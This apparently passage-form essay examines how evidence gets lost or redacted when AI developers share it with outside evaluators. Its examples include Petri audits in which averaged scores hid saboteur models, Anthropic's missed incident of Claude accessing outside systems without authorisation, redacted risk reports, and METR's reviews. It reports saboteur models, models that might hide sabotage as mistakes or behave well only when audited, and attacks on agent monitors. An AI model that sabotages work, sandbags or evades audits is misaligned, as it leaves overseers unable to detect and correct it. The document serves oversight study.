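Petri's overall report and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The judge model had nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but when Petri combined thousands of results, the overall report left out the incriminating examples and high scores on a few transcripts barely changed the averages. In a hypothetical run where 20 of 2,100 transcripts scored 9 out of 10 and the rest averaged 2, the overall average would be only 2.07. Measuring the share of facts present in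 a medical note similarly hid a missing allergy.

Bowman recovered the evidence by opening the transcripts with the highest scores. Scores for sabotage and for bizarre behaviour both helped. He needed the original transcripts and a way to know which ones to open first, so his success supports sending a judge the worst cases along with any average.

The test was harder than a real audit in one respect. The benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the saboteurs' average scores look normal. All three saboteurs would have stood out on scores alone if they had been compared with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5.

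In a more important respect it was easier, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage. Some of them stated their goal outright in their reasoning. They also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor model more chances to catch them. A model that recognised the audit and behaved well throughout would leave no sabotage in the transcripts. If a model's sabotage looked like honest mistakes, it might be detectable only from the model's average performance over many tasks, and Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their auditing agents investigate this effectively.

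The sample was also tiny. Detecting three out of three saboteurs is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 30%, even for saboteurs as overt as these. The result depends on one expert, who helped write the paper.

### A search that missed an incident

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a selection loss in real use. During some cybersecurity tests, Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

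Anthropic found three such incidents in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them in July 2026. To disclose them quickly, it had relied on an AI agent to search, and the search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff noticed the set, which contained a fourth incident, in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

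Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that had them. This search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. The result is reassuring, although Claude would not have seen a transcript with no recognisable sign of internet access. Having an outside judge also had a side benefit, since preparing the packet for METR led Anthropic to discover a gap in its own search.

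### Two versions of a risk report

Outside reviewers usually depend on what a developer gives them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models is low, but the public version omits some material. METR reads a fuller version and publishes a review, so it judges Anthropic's evidence and also acts as an evidence gatherer for the review's readers.

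In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

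This is a rare comparison of two packets on the same question. The extra evidence didn't reverse the verdict, but it weakened one of the reasons for it, and that reason will matter more as models become more capable. The comparison is informal, however, because the reviewers didn't first record a verdict based on the public version alone. Readers also can't see the examples to judge how much difference they should make.

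Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither, but readers still lacked the evidence because Anthropic had removed the examples from the risk report. Counting the redactions in a review can therefore understate how much the public is missing. METR's packet was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report, so they could not discover any monitoring weakness that the report's writers had left out or never noticed.

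The public version of the same risk report also omitted some of the uncertainty in the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate but did not show how close it was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

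### An assessment with most of the key evidence removed

METR also investigated the speed-up itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

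METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers can still examine the benchmark analysis, which gave an estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, or 1.1 to 2.9 times under other assumptions. But the final judgement also rested on evidence METR could not describe, including key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress. According to Brinsa, METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

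METR reduced the harm by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table works rather like the markers that helped models find deleted lines in AbsenceBench. Readers can see roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but not which conclusion it would support. METR also disclosed that, partway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, so METR reached no conclusion about it.

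Redactions have mattered much less in some of METR's other work. Sato, who answered questions for METR about its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, said that the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions. The redactions covered some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to this checklist made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the text says so.

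Seeing more evidence does not always make the judge more favourable to the developer. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that the risk from automated research was very low, and Anthropic gave METR extra non-public material for a review of the report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

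### Reasons for redaction and terms of access

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company does not publish everything because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic said the redactions in the November assessment were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

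The concern about speeding up rivals is reasonable, since publishing ways to accelerate AI research could add to the risk that METR was studying. But redaction also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and a reader can't tell which motive explains a given redaction. In Milgrom's theory of disclosure, the reader would assume the worst about anything withheld. That inference is weaker here because a developer with nothing embarrassing to hide would also have reasons to redact. An outsider who has seen the redacted evidence can partly fill the gap by stating whether a conclusion depends on that evidence, as METR's agreement allowed it to.

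In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's, with company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI has described a different arrangement, in which outside teams use their own methods to assess a particular capability or risk. The subjects assessed for GPT-5 included deception, offensive cybersecurity and the ability to work alone for long periods.

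Broad access should reduce follow-up loss, because an evaluator who notices something odd can look into it without negotiating a new agreement. A team that assesses one capability may have less freedom to do this, although several teams with different methods may notice different problems.

Evaluators can also gather evidence themselves. METR lists two exercises from 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which its staff spent three weeks attacking systems that monitor AI agents. An employee of Redwood Research also took part in the OpenAI exercise. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. A review of a written report could have missed them, since a developer can't describe a weakness it doesn't know about.

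The developer still controls evaluators' access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has likened embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and because some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR took no payment for the November assessment, but it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Even an evaluator that can publish without a veto has a reason to soften its criticism if it wants to be invited back.
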